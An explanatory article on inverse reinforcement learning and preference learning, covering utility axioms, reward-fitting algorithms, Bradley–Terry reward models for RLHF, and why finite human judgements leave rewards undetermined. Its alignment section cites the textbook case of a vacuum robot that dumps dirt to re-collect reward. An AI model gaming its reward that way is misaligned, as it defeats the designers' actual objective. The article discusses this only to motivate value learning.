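# Inferring a utility function from a finite sample of human judgements: sampling error and the limits of inverse reinforcement learning

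## What is being estimated, and what counts as error

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what someone values from a record of what they did. Preference learning, a closely related method, infers it from which of two options a person says they would rather have. Both use a limited number of human judgements to produce a function that assigns numbers to outcomes or actions. The function usually has to cover far more situations than those judgements do, so the main question is how far it can be trusted in the remaining situations.

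Stuart Russell posed the IRL problem in 1998. According to an introduction on the forum LessWrong, he had several motives, including two practical uses. Humans and animals have no visible reward function, so a scientist who wants to model them must infer one. A machine learning a task from demonstrations could also use the demonstrator's reward as an intermediate step. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described all the reward functions under which a given pattern of behaviour is optimal. They derived three algorithms for choosing among them, but only one handles the realistic case where the observer has a finite set of action sequences.

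Alignment researchers became interested in IRL because objectives are hard to write down. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt, so it dumps the dirt and cleans it up again. Learning the objective from people looked like a way to avoid this problem. Owain Evans and a co-author name Russell as the most notable advocate of using IRL to learn human values. The machine need not adopt those values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot should learn that its owner wants coffee in the morning without coming to want coffee itself.

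In *What is ambitious value learning?*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah describes a demanding version of the project, which is to infer an explicit utility function that captures what humans care about. A system more capable than people could maximise this function and do better for them than they could do themselves. Much IRL work aims instead at imitation, which at best matches human performance. Shah assumes unlimited computing power and data, including the ability to place a person in any simulated environment, with false memories, and watch what they do. This assumption lets him set aside two practical problems that arise with a finite sample: using the function before it has converged, and using it in circumstances where it no longer holds.

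### Utility over outcomes and over gambles

A utility function u gives each outcome a number. Any numbers in the right order are enough to rank outcomes, but not to make choices under uncertainty, because the standard rule is to pick the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average of its possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

An estimated utility function can rank every outcome correctly and still lead to the wrong choice, because the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities also matter. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the chance of rain is 0.6. Being dry but carrying an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has utility 0, and being dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella is then worth 5, and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.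 If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the ranking of outcomes is the same, but taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 4.4, so leaving it is now the better choice.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 where those gaps come from. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, restate their four axioms with fruit and chocolate:

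- Completeness: the person can compare any two gambles, even if the verdict is indifference.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between apple and chocolate to the same coin flip between banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if a banana ranks between the other two, some weighting of the coin makes the person indifferent between the banana and a flip for apple or chocolate.

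Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them through its expected value. That function is unique up to positive affine transformation, so a·u + b represents the same preferences as u for any a > 0 and any b. Temperature scales can be rescaled and shifted in the same way. Buchak concludes in *Decision Theory* that a feature such as the zero point is not a real fact about the person's utilities.

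As a running example, let outcomes be amounts x of a single good, and let the judgements cover amounts from 0 to 10. The scale and zero point of u are arbitrary, so we can set u(0) = 0 and u(10) = 5. Suppose a person chooses between 8 units for certain and a gamble that gives 10 units with probability p and nothing otherwise. If they are indifferent at p = 0.9, then u(8) = 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5. The first eight units add 4.5 to utility and the last two add only 0.5, so extra units are worth less to this person as the amount grows.

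Buchak notes that the theorem allows an observer to determine a person's entire utility function from pairwise preferences, even if the person could not report it by introspection. But the result assumes that the observer has the person's verdict on every pair of gambles, which no experimenter ever does.

### Rewards, policies and discounting

Most human behaviour is a sequence of actions, which IRL usually models as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the person takes an action, and the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and that action. A policy is a rule for choosing the action in each state. A reward function r scores each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards, so the value of a policy is the expectation of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … . With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step for ever is worth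 10.

Summed reward serves as utility here, but the four axioms do not guarantee that it can. Bowling and colleagues apply the axioms to whole histories of observations and actions. One can always define the reward for a step as the utility it adds to the history so far, but this reward may depend on everything that came before. A reward that depends only on the latest step requires a fifth axiom. Under this axiom, placing the same step t in front of two histories must multiply the strength of preference between them by a factor γ(t) that depends only on the step. When γ(t) = 1, for example, a person facing two equally likely histories must not mind which of them the extra step delays. Utility then takes the form u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where t·h is the history h with step t placed first. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, derive a similar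 form from preferences without memory, and find that the ordinary sum of rewards requires an even stronger constraint.

In both forms the discount can vary from step to step, whereas the standard model keeps it constant. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes this difference. It also reports earlier work that defined a task in three ways, as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories. Under each definition, there is some task that no one-step reward can express. Fitting an ordinary reward function therefore makes a substantial assumption about the person, because someone can satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and so have a utility function, without having a reward function of the form the researcher is looking for.

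### Finitely many judgements, infinitely many outcomes

In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) define the problem as finding the reward function that best explains a finite set of trajectories, each a list of states and the actions taken in them. The observer knows the possible states and actions and how the world responds. In their example, the data are recordings of drivers joining a busy motorway, and the unknown is the drivers' preferences between safety and speed. The reward function is worth inferring because it transfers to new conditions. A small change in how the car responds can make a copied policy useless without changing the driver's preferences.

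The observer also needs a choice model to infer preferences from behaviour. This is an assumed rule linking a person's utility to what they choose, including their mistakes. The simplest rule is that people always choose the best option. Others let people err at random, but make an error less likely the more utility it loses.

In the running example there are infinitely many amounts between 0 and 10 alone, and infinitely many more above 10. Infinitely many functions pass through any finite list of values, so an estimate at an untested amount rests on some assumption about the shape of u. Three properties do most of the work:

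- A function is continuous if its value never jumps. Utility that leaps by 1 at the moment a debt is fully paid is not continuous in the amount paid.
- It is Lipschitz if its rate of change has a ceiling L, so that |u(x) − u(y)| is at most L times the distance between x and y. The function x/2 is Lipschitz with L = 1/2, while √x is continuous but not Lipschitz, since it becomes ever steeper towards zero.
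- It is unbounded above if it eventually passes every number, as log(1 + x) does and x/(1 + x), which never reaches 1, does not.

A function can be both Lipschitz and unbounded, as log(1 + x) is. The estimated values in the running example show that L is at least 4.5/8, or about 0.56. They don't put an upper limit on L, because u could rise steeply between two tested amounts or beyond the last one. They also don't show whether u has an upper bound, though some versions of the axioms that allow gambles with infinitely many outcomes require utility to be bounded.

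### Four sources of error

An estimate can be wrong because of non-identifiability, which means that the data, however plentiful, do not single out one utility function or reward. If an experimenter asks only about guaranteed amounts, such as whether the person would like 8 units or 10, and the person always takes more, every increasing utility function fits. A million such choices would not distinguish u(8) = 4.5 from u(8) = 1. In IRL the standard example is a reward of zero everywhere, which fits any behaviour because it makes all behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and found it in all three of their settings, including the two where the observer knows the whole policy. The free choice of scale and zero point does not count as an error, because it changes no decision.

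Sampling noise, by contrast, arises because people do not always answer the same question the same way. Someone indifferent between 8 units and the 90% gamble would choose the 8 units about half the time. In 20 independent askings, the standard deviation of that count is about 2.2, or 11% of the total, so choosing them 8 or 12 times would be unremarkable. In 2,000 independent askings, it is about 1% of the total. More data of the same kind fixes only this error.

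Extrapolation error concerns outcomes unlike any in the sample. Arora and Doshi observe that demonstrations often cover only a fraction of the possible states, while the reward function should reflect the person's preferences over all of them. Two functions can both match the running example up to 10 but differ beyond it. For example, one might stay at 5 while the other keeps rising by 0.25 per unit, its average rate between 8 and 10. At x = 100 they give 5 and 27.5. Judgements about amounts from 0 to 10 fit both equally well, so collecting more of them would not reduce the disagreement.

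The last source of error is a wrong choice model. Suppose this person's true utility for 8 units is 4, and they treat a stated 90% chance as though it were 80%. They will be indifferent at a stated 90%, since 0.8 × 5 = 4, but an experimenter who assumes they use the stated odds will record 4.5. Repeating the question will make the experimenter more confident in 4.5 without correcting the error. The choice model can also be wrong in ways that don't involve misjudged odds. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that people who know a robot is learning from them should be expected to teach, for instance by showing it where the spare coffee is, and a standard IRL algorithm would treat that detour as the best way to get coffee. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, study how much of this kind of error the inference can tolerate.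 The problem is central to ambitious value learning because a system can only improve on human choices if it can tell mistakes from preferences. In a follow-up post, *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, Shah concedes that people are so complicated that any specific model of their mistakes will be wrong.

All of this assumes that there is a true utility function for an estimate to get wrong. Buchak describes an ongoing dispute over whether preferences merely reveal a person's utility or define it, and people's choices often violate the axioms, in which case no utility function represents them. One reply, in the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, is to rank all possible courses of action from best to worst and call "true" any utility function under which the top one is optimal. Another commenter objected that the ranking would require many hard judgement calls,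 with no independent standard to check them against. The mathematical results assume a true u and do not address the dispute.

### Error in the estimate and regret from using it

Regret is the true utility lost by following the chosen policy instead of the best one available. It depends on the options as well as on the estimate. For example, suppose the person's assistant must choose between 8 units for certain and a 20% chance of 100 units, with nothing otherwise. The certain 8 units are worth 4.5 under both of the earlier functions, which diverge above 10. The gamble is worth 0.2 × 5 = 1 under the flat function and 0.2 × 27.5 = 5.5 under the rising one.

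If the assistant believes the flat function but the rising one is true, it takes the 8 units and loses 1 in expected utility. In the reverse case, it gambles and loses 3.5, although the error at x = 100 is 22.5 in both cases. If the chance of 100 units is cut from 20% to 1%, the same error causes no loss, because the assistant takes the 8 units whichever function it believes.

If the estimate of every available option's expected utility is within ε of the truth, regret is at most 2ε, because the chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the best option's and each of the two can be off by at most ε. A small average error is not enough, because a single badly overrated option may be the one that gets chosen. The bound is looser for long sequences of decisions, where an error of up to ε in the reward at each step can add up to an error of ε/(1 − γ) in the value of a policy, which is 100ε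 when the discount factor γ is 0.99.

Arora and Doshi similarly favour scoring IRL methods by the gap in value between the learned policy and the demonstrator's, with both values computed from the true reward. When the demonstrator acts optimally, this gap is the regret. They reject the distance between the learned and true reward functions because functions that differ only in scale or by an added constant prescribe the same behaviour, and functions that agree almost everywhere can prescribe very different behaviour. They also reject counting the states in which the two policies differ, since one wrong action in a crucial state can ruin the task. Researchers can compute the value gap in experiments where they wrote the true reward, but not for a real person whose values are unknown.

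## Fitting a reward function to observed choices

Because many reward functions usually fit the same choices equally well, every fitting procedure needs some further rule to settle on one.

A two-state example shows this for IRL. Each step in state 0 gives a reward of r₀, and each step in state 1 gives a reward of r₁. At every step the person can stay or switch, and the discount factor is 0.9. The person starts in state 0, switches at once, and stays in state 1 from then on.

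### Optimality inequalities and the margin

Ng and Russell assume that the person acts optimally, so the action taken in each state must be worth at least as much as any alternative. In the example, staying in state 0 for ever is worth 10r₀, and switching is worth r₀ + 0.9 × 10r₁ = r₀ + 9r₁. The person switched, so r₀ + 9r₁ ≥ 10r₀, which simplifies to r₁ ≥ r₀. Their decision to stay in state 1 gives the same inequality. Rewards of 0 and 1 satisfy it, as do rewards of −100 and 3, and a reward of zero everywhere.

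*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) gives the general version for a finite set of states, when the observer knows the whole policy and how the world responds to each action. P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the person's own actions, and Pₐ is the matrix under some other action a. The values of the states are v = (I − γP)⁻¹r, where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal if (P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹r has no negative entry for any a.

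To choose among the rewards that pass this test, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* favours those that most sharply separate the observed policy from its rivals. The resulting program maximises

Σₛ (value of the observed action in s − value of the best other action in s) − λ Σₛ |r(s)|,

where "value" means the expected value of the next state. The first sum is the margin. The second is a penalty of strength λ that pushes rewards towards zero, on the view that few states matter. A cap, |r(s)| ≤ R, stops the margin from growing without limit. The output is a single reward for each state.

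In the example, the margin is r₁ − r₀ in each of the two states, so the program maximises 2(r₁ − r₀) − λ(|r₀| + |r₁|). With a cap of 1 and λ below 2, the solution is r₀ = −1 and r₁ = 1. With λ above 2, the penalty outweighs the margin and both rewards are zero. Raising the cap to 10 with λ below 2 gives r₀ = −10 and r₁ = 10. The person's behaviour is the same in all three cases, so the solutions differ only because the researcher chose a different cap or penalty.

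Zhu and colleagues tested the program on a 16 × 16 grid in which a simulated agent moves around collecting rewards. They supplied the agent's complete optimal policy, so there was no sampling error. The recovered and true rewards had a cosine similarity of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match up to scale and a random guess scores about 0. The best actions under the recovered reward matched those under the true reward in 94% of states. The remaining 6% may be ties, because the inequalities allow other actions to be exactly as good as the observed one.

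Real demonstrations are harder to fit. An animal in a laboratory task may pursue one subgoal and then another, so that no single reward makes its whole record optimal. Zhu and colleagues warn that the program is then likely to return a reward of zero everywhere. They split the record into stretches, fit a separate reward to each, and apply the inequalities only to the states visited in that stretch.

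### Matching the demonstrator's features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, aim to perform as well as the demonstrator rather than find the true reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(s) = w·φ(s), with unknown weights w. For a driver, the features might record whether the car has just hit another or is in the middle lane. A policy's feature expectations μ are the expected discounted totals of each feature under that policy, so its value is w·μ.

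The input is a set of demonstrated trajectories, from which the algorithm estimates the demonstrator's feature expectations, μ_E. It also needs the features, a model of the environment and a method for finding the best policy for any given reward. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, with length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin t.
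3. If t is at most a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

In the two-state example, let the features be visits to state 0 and visits to state 1. The demonstrator's discounted visits are (1, 9). If the first policy is to stay in state 0, its visits are (10, 0). The weights that most favour the demonstrator are about (−0.71, 0.71), with a margin of 12.7. The best policy for these weights is to switch to state 1 and stay there. The demonstrator did the same, so the margin falls to zero and the algorithm stops.

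The algorithm outputs a list of policies. The designer can inspect them and pick one, or draw one at random at the start of each run. For the random draw, the designer sets the probabilities so that this mixture's average feature expectations are within ε of the demonstrator's. The mixture's true value is then within ε of the demonstrator's for every weight vector that satisfies the size limit. Abbeel and Ng point out that this guarantee does not depend on recovering the true reward. If the features leave something out, the loss grows at most in proportion to the largest reward they omit.

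This makes the method good for imitation, but the weights it infers are weaker evidence about values. The match in features holds in the environment where the algorithm computed it. If the roads or the car change, someone has to compute a new policy from a set of weights, and the guarantee doesn't establish which weights are right.

### Maximum entropy

Matching features does not even determine the behaviour. A person who spends, on average, five of the next ten steps in each of the two states might toss a coin once and spend all ten steps in whichever state it picks, or might toss a coin at every step. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) object that earlier feature-matching methods had no principled way to choose between such patterns.

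Their rule is to choose the distribution over paths that has the highest entropy, meaning the one that is as spread out as possible while still matching the observed feature counts. In the coin example, that is the distribution that gives all 1,024 ten-step paths the same probability. When the world responds predictably to each action, the rule leads to a simple formula:

P(path) = exp(total reward of the path) / Z,

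where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path worth 1 more is about 2.7 times as likely. This is also a choice model, because it allows people to take inferior paths.

The input is again trajectories, features and a model of the environment, and the output is a set of reward weights and a randomised policy. The algorithm maximises the likelihood, which is the probability that the formula gives to the observed paths. In repeated small steps, it computes how often each feature would occur under the current weights, compares this with the data, and raises the weights of features that it underpredicts. In predictable environments, the likelihood has no local peaks below its maximum, so these steps lead to a best fit. Where outcomes are partly random, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect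 on behaviour.

If the entropy rule is applied to the example without a discount, as in Ziebart and colleagues' method, each step is spent in state 1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(r₀ − r₁)). For someone who spends nine of ten steps there, the best fit is r₁ − r₀ = ln 9, or about 2.2. But the person in the example goes straight to state 1 and never leaves. Raising r₁ − r₀ always makes that record more probable, so there is no finite best fit. Adding a penalty on large weights makes the best fit finite. This penalty can be derived from sampling error, and is then stronger on features whose averages are less certain.

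Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, tracked over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. They described over 300,000 road segments with 22 features covering road type, speed, lanes and turns. They fitted the weights on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.4% for a model that always chose the fastest route. At least 90% of the distance matched in 53.0% of trips, compared with 43.1% for the fastest-route model.

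These results are evidence that the weights predict routes in the same city. They do not test whether drivers value a left turn at the fitted number of seconds, and a different set of weights might predict nearly as well. Even so, the approach spread widely. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called its successor, maximum causal entropy, the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

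### A prior over reward functions

Bayesian IRL assigns probabilities to many reward functions instead of choosing one. Ramachandran and Amir argued in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) that a typical problem contains too little information to support a single reward function. Their method takes a list of observed state–action pairs, a model of the environment and a prior, a probability distribution over reward functions that is set before any behaviour is observed. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the behaviour to obtain the posterior, the updated distribution.

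The likelihood that a person takes action a in state s is proportional to exp(αQ*(s, a)), where Q*(s, a) is the value of taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards, and α measures how reliably the person picks good actions. At α = 0 they choose at random, and as α grows their choices approach optimality. Doubling α while halving every reward leaves the likelihood unchanged, so behaviour alone does not show whether a person is reliable with mild preferences or erratic with strong ones.

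In the two-state example, the two actions differ in value by 0.9(r₁ − r₀), whichever state the person is in. The probability of the observed action is therefore 1/(1 + exp(−0.9α(r₁ − r₀))). At α = 1, rewards of −1 and 1 give each observed action a probability of 0.86, and the zero reward gives it 0.5. After ten such actions, the likelihoods are about 0.22 and 0.001 respectively. The zero reward passed the optimality test, but it explains the actions poorly under this model, because a person who cared about nothing would have chosen at random.

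The size of the rewards still comes largely from the prior. Suppose that before seeing any behaviour, every pair of rewards between −1 and 1 is equally likely. If the person is perfectly reliable, the observation rules out the half of those pairs with r₀ above r₁, and the remaining pairs average r₀ = −1/3 and r₁ = 1/3. With α = 1 and only the first move observed, the averages are about −0.14 and 0.14. Doubling the prior's range would double the estimates for the perfectly reliable person.

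Ramachandran and Amir choose a prior over rewards to suit the problem. A Laplace prior, sharply peaked at zero, suits tasks where most states have negligible rewards. A prior with peaks at both ends of the reward range suits planning tasks with a few goal states. For adventure games, they use a prior that links the rewards of neighbouring situations, reasoning that a locked door no longer matters once the player has the treasure.

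The posterior mean is the best estimate of the reward when error is measured by squared distance. For choosing actions, Ramachandran and Amir prove that the best policy for that mean reward minimises the expected loss in value. Computing the mean exactly is hard, so their algorithm, PolicyWalk, uses a random walk to sample reward functions in proportion to their posterior probability, then averages the samples. On random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, it recovered both rewards and policies substantially better than Ng and Russell's method did, but the simulated demonstrators were imperfect, which favours a method that allows for mistakes. PolicyWalk is also slow, because it must repeatedly compute optimal policies. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced a sampler that needs less computation and also handles continuous state spaces.

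### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

Preference learning replaces trajectories with direct comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)))).

This is the same logistic curve as in the two-state example, but applied to a difference in utility instead of a difference between the values of two actions. Maximum likelihood estimation then finds the utilities that make the recorded verdicts most probable. The input is a list of pairs with a winner for each, and the output is a utility for each option.

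Suppose A beats B in 73 of 100 trials, B beats C in 73 of 100, and A beats C in 88 of 100. The log-likelihood adds up the logarithm of the predicted probability of each verdict:

73 ln P(A over B) + 27 ln P(B over A) + 73 ln P(B over C) + 27 ln P(C over B) + 88 ln P(A over C) + 12 ln P(C over A).

The likelihood is highest when every option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A won 73 + 88 = 161 times and B won 27 + 73 = 100 times. The formula depends only on differences in utility, so the researcher can set u(C) = 0. The solution is then u(A) = 1.99 and u(B) = 1.00, so the utilities of A, B and C are about 2, 1 and 0.

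The model fits three win rates with only two free numbers, so the data also provide a small check on it. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C. Both of those are 73 to 27, or 2.7 to 1, which implies odds of 7.3 to 1 for A over C, or 88 wins in 100. If A had beaten C only 73 times, the best fit would have predicted 66 wins for A over B, 66 for B over C and 80 for A over C, and the gaps between these predictions and the data would have cast doubt on the choice model.

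Unanimous verdicts cause the same problem as the person who never leaves state 1. If A beats B in ten trials out of ten, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap between their rewards grows, so maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate. A common fix, called regularisation, subtracts a penalty for large values, which is equivalent to using a prior centred on zero. If the prior on the gap is a normal distribution, the best estimate is about 1.6 with variance 1 and about 3.4 with variance 10, and the researcher cannot determine from ten verdicts which variance to use.

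### Reward models for language models

Reward models for language models apply this calculation on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers have used to train assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, annotators compare two answers to the same prompt. Developers cannot list a utility for every possible answer, so they train a neural network r(x, y) that scores an answer y to a prompt x. Training minimises the average of −ln P(preferred answer over rejected answer), with the network's scores in place of the utilities. The network usually starts as a copy of a language model, with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Developers then train the assistant to produce answers that score highly.

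The network will score any text, including answers unlike those the annotators judged. In the three-option example, a fourth option D that nobody had compared with anything would have no estimate, but a network would give it a score based on whatever resemblance to A, B and C it had learned to use. The choice among the functions that fit the verdicts then depends on the network's design, starting point and training procedure, which are much harder to inspect than a prior written down in advance.

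Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observes that the RLHF literature seldom mentions IRL, although the two are closely related. He attributes this to the way RLHF developed, through engineering. He also notes that a reward model compresses many kinds of preference into one number, and that training treats an annotator's verdicts as independent even though preferences can shift over a long session. He describes the Bradley–Terry model as the most common reward model.

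Learned rewards are now central to training language models. Manning's textbook chapter *Reward Modeling* describes reward models as core to modern RLHF and as stand-ins for the real objective in later training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that collecting human preference comparisons can cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and that as of 2026 no open model had been released with fully open human preference data. Outsiders therefore cannot check which prompts and answers the comparisons covered.

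Zhu and colleagues note that inferred rewards are also used in autonomous driving and robotics, and increasingly in psychology and neuroscience, where researchers estimate the rewards behind the behaviour of animals and people. They worry about reproducibility in those last two fields because most IRL methods search for a local optimum. Two runs on the same data can therefore return different rewards, and later experiments may build on either one.

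### Where the single answer comes from

Adding a third state makes it easier to see how much the selection rule contributes to the estimate. Suppose the person can move from any state to any other, and always goes straight to state 2 and stays there. Their behaviour shows that r₂ is at least as large as r₀ and r₁, but not which of r₀ and r₁ is larger. With a cap of 1, Ng and Russell's program returns (−1, −1, 1) when λ is below 1.5, (0, 0, 1) when λ is between 1.5 and 3, and zeros above that. States 0 and 1 get equal rewards in every case. If state 2 later became unavailable, a machine using this estimate would treat the other two as interchangeable, though nobody ever saw the person choose between them.

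A Bayesian who has a uniform prior over the same range and assumes the person is perfectly reliable gets posterior means of −0.25, −0.25 and 0.5. These also tie states 0 and 1. The full posterior gives a 50% chance that r₀ is larger than r₁, which shows that the order is unknown, but reporting only the means loses that information.

Ramachandran and Amir prove that when the person's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's method returns the single most probable reward under a Laplace prior. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show more generally that most earlier IRL algorithms, despite their different selection rules, amount to finding the most probable reward under some Bayesian model. Researchers who pick a margin or a penalty have therefore usually made an assumption about which rewards are plausible, even if they never wrote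 down a prior. That assumption may be a good one, since most states in a navigation task, for instance, probably do have negligible rewards, but the evidence for it has to come from outside the demonstrations.

In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) estimate the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function under which the observed behaviour is optimal. They leave the choice of one reward function to a later step.

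## What unlimited choices would still leave undetermined

Infinitely many reward functions stay in the feasible reward set however long the observer watches, as Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli note in *Reward Compatibility* (2025). To separate this problem from sampling error, suppose the observer has the right choice model and an endless record in which the person keeps returning to every state and trying every action. Counting then gives the person's policy and the environment's transition probabilities exactly. The reward function is still only partially identifiable, because the data rule out some reward functions but leave many that fit perfectly.

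### Constants, scale and potential shaping

Part of what remains undetermined is the utility function's scale and zero point, which can usually be set arbitrarily without harm. The zero point can't be if the person can end the task early, because adding a bonus to every step would then give them a reason to keep going. Nor can the scale if the person sometimes errs and the observer already knows how reliable they are.

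A less obvious freedom comes from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999). Designers sometimes add bonuses to a reward function to help a machine learn faster, and the bonuses can change what it learns to do. If it earns a bonus for approaching a goal and pays nothing for moving away, it can go round in circles collecting bonuses. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition for undiscounted tasks, which is that the bonuses around any closed loop should add up to zero. Ng and colleagues proved that the best policies stay the same if the bonus is a difference in potential:

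R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state. The potential Φ can be any function of the state, as long as it is zero in states where the task has ended. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, … the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … .

Every term except −Φ(s₀) cancels, so all policies starting in s₀ change in value by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. Adding a constant to every reward is the special case in which Φ is equal everywhere. No other kind of bonus is certain to preserve the best policies unless the designer knows more about the environment.

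In the two-state example of the previous section, give the person two buttons. Green keeps them in their current state, and red moves them to the other one. They press red in state 0 and green in state 1. One explanation is that each step in state 1 is worth 1 and each step in state 0 is worth nothing. With γ = 0.9, shaping this reward with Φ(0) = 9 and Φ(1) = 10 gives the following:

- Red in state 0: 0 + 9 − 9 = 0.
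- Green in state 0: 0 + 8.1 − 9 = −0.9.
- Green in state 1: 1 + 9 − 10 = 0.
- Red in state 1: 1 + 8.1 − 10 = −0.9.

Under the new reward, the person doesn't care which state they are in but dislikes pressing green in state 0 and red in state 1. We will call the original the place reward and the shaped version the button reward. Both rewards produce the same behaviour, including the same rate of mistakes in someone who errs at random.

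### The feasible reward set written out

Potential shaping leads to an explicit formula for the whole feasible reward set. Let v(s) be the value of acting optimally from state s onwards. Any action the person takes must be worth exactly v(s), and any action they never take may fall short of that by some amount A(s, a) ≥ 0. An action is worth its immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, so

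r(s, a) = v(s) − γE[v(s′) | s, a] − A(s, a),

with A(s, a) = 0 for the actions the person takes. Every choice of v and of non-negative shortfalls gives a feasible reward, and every feasible reward has this form. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the version for tasks with a fixed number of steps. In the example, v(0) = 9, v(1) = 10 and shortfalls of 0.9 give the place reward. Setting v to zero and keeping the shortfalls gives the button reward, and setting everything to zero gives the reward of zero everywhere.

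If the person sometimes errs, the frequency of each mistake reveals the size of the shortfall. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study a person who maximises reward plus λ times the entropy of their choices, which is the maximum causal entropy model. The rewards that fit a policy π are then

r(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′) | s, a],

where v now includes the value of entropy and can still be any function of the state. With 10 states and 5 actions, for example, there are 50 rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 40 independent numbers. That leaves 10 free values, one for each state.

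Setting v to zero gives r = λ ln π, the reward of someone who considers only the present step. Cao and colleagues argue that many IRL methods tacitly make this assumption when they start from the maximum entropy formula for paths. The reward remains undetermined because a person may choose an action for its own sake or for where it leads, and their policy in one environment combines the two motives.

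*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to general state and action spaces, including continuous ones, where the rewards of state–action pairs that never occur are also undetermined. Some recent work chooses one reward function from the set by convention. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule, and *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for rewards that are sparse or have low rank. These rules define a clear target for estimation but, like a margin or a penalty, add no evidence about the person.

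### When the ambiguity matters

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the estimate is for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats the ambiguity as harmless if every reward function that fits the data gives the same answer to the question at hand. If the question is which policy is best in the environment where the observer collected the data, the place reward and the button reward give the same answer, but the zero reward does not. To exclude the zero reward, the observer must know that the person takes every optimal action at least some of the time, so that an action they never take must be worse.

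Even in the same environment, agreement about the best policy may not be enough. Skalse and colleagues point out that practical learning algorithms may not find the best policy, in which case the ranking of the others matters too. If a person always presses the right button, their choices fit a shortfall of 0.9 for pressing the wrong one just as well as a shortfall of 50. The difference matters for a machine that occasionally presses the wrong button.

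The ambiguity causes more serious trouble when the environment changes. Suppose someone rewires the buttons so that red now keeps the person where they are and green moves them. Under the place reward, the best plan from state 0 is to press green once and then red for ever, which is worth 9. The button reward still favours red in state 0, so a machine that follows it never leaves and earns nothing. Green carried a −0.9 penalty because pressing it used to mean one more step in state 0. A reward of this kind, which depends only on the state and action, has the old transition probabilities built into it and does not adjust when they change.

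Letting the reward depend on the next state as well would fix this error. The bonus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) would then depend on the state the person actually reached, and the shaped reward would favour green after the rewiring. But this richer reward function creates another ambiguity. Suppose an action leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal probability. Rewards of 1 and 1 have the same average as rewards of 10 and −8, so behaviour cannot distinguish them. If the probability of X drops to 10%, the first pair still averages 1 but the second averages −6.2. Behaviour in the original environment places no constraint at all on the rewards for transitions that never happened there.

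Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the transition probabilities have changed, a reward function that fits the original data perfectly can have any average values in the new environment. They say this could matter for robots trained in a simulator whose physics differ slightly from reality. Their result is a worst case, and it depends on allowing the reward to vary with the next state.

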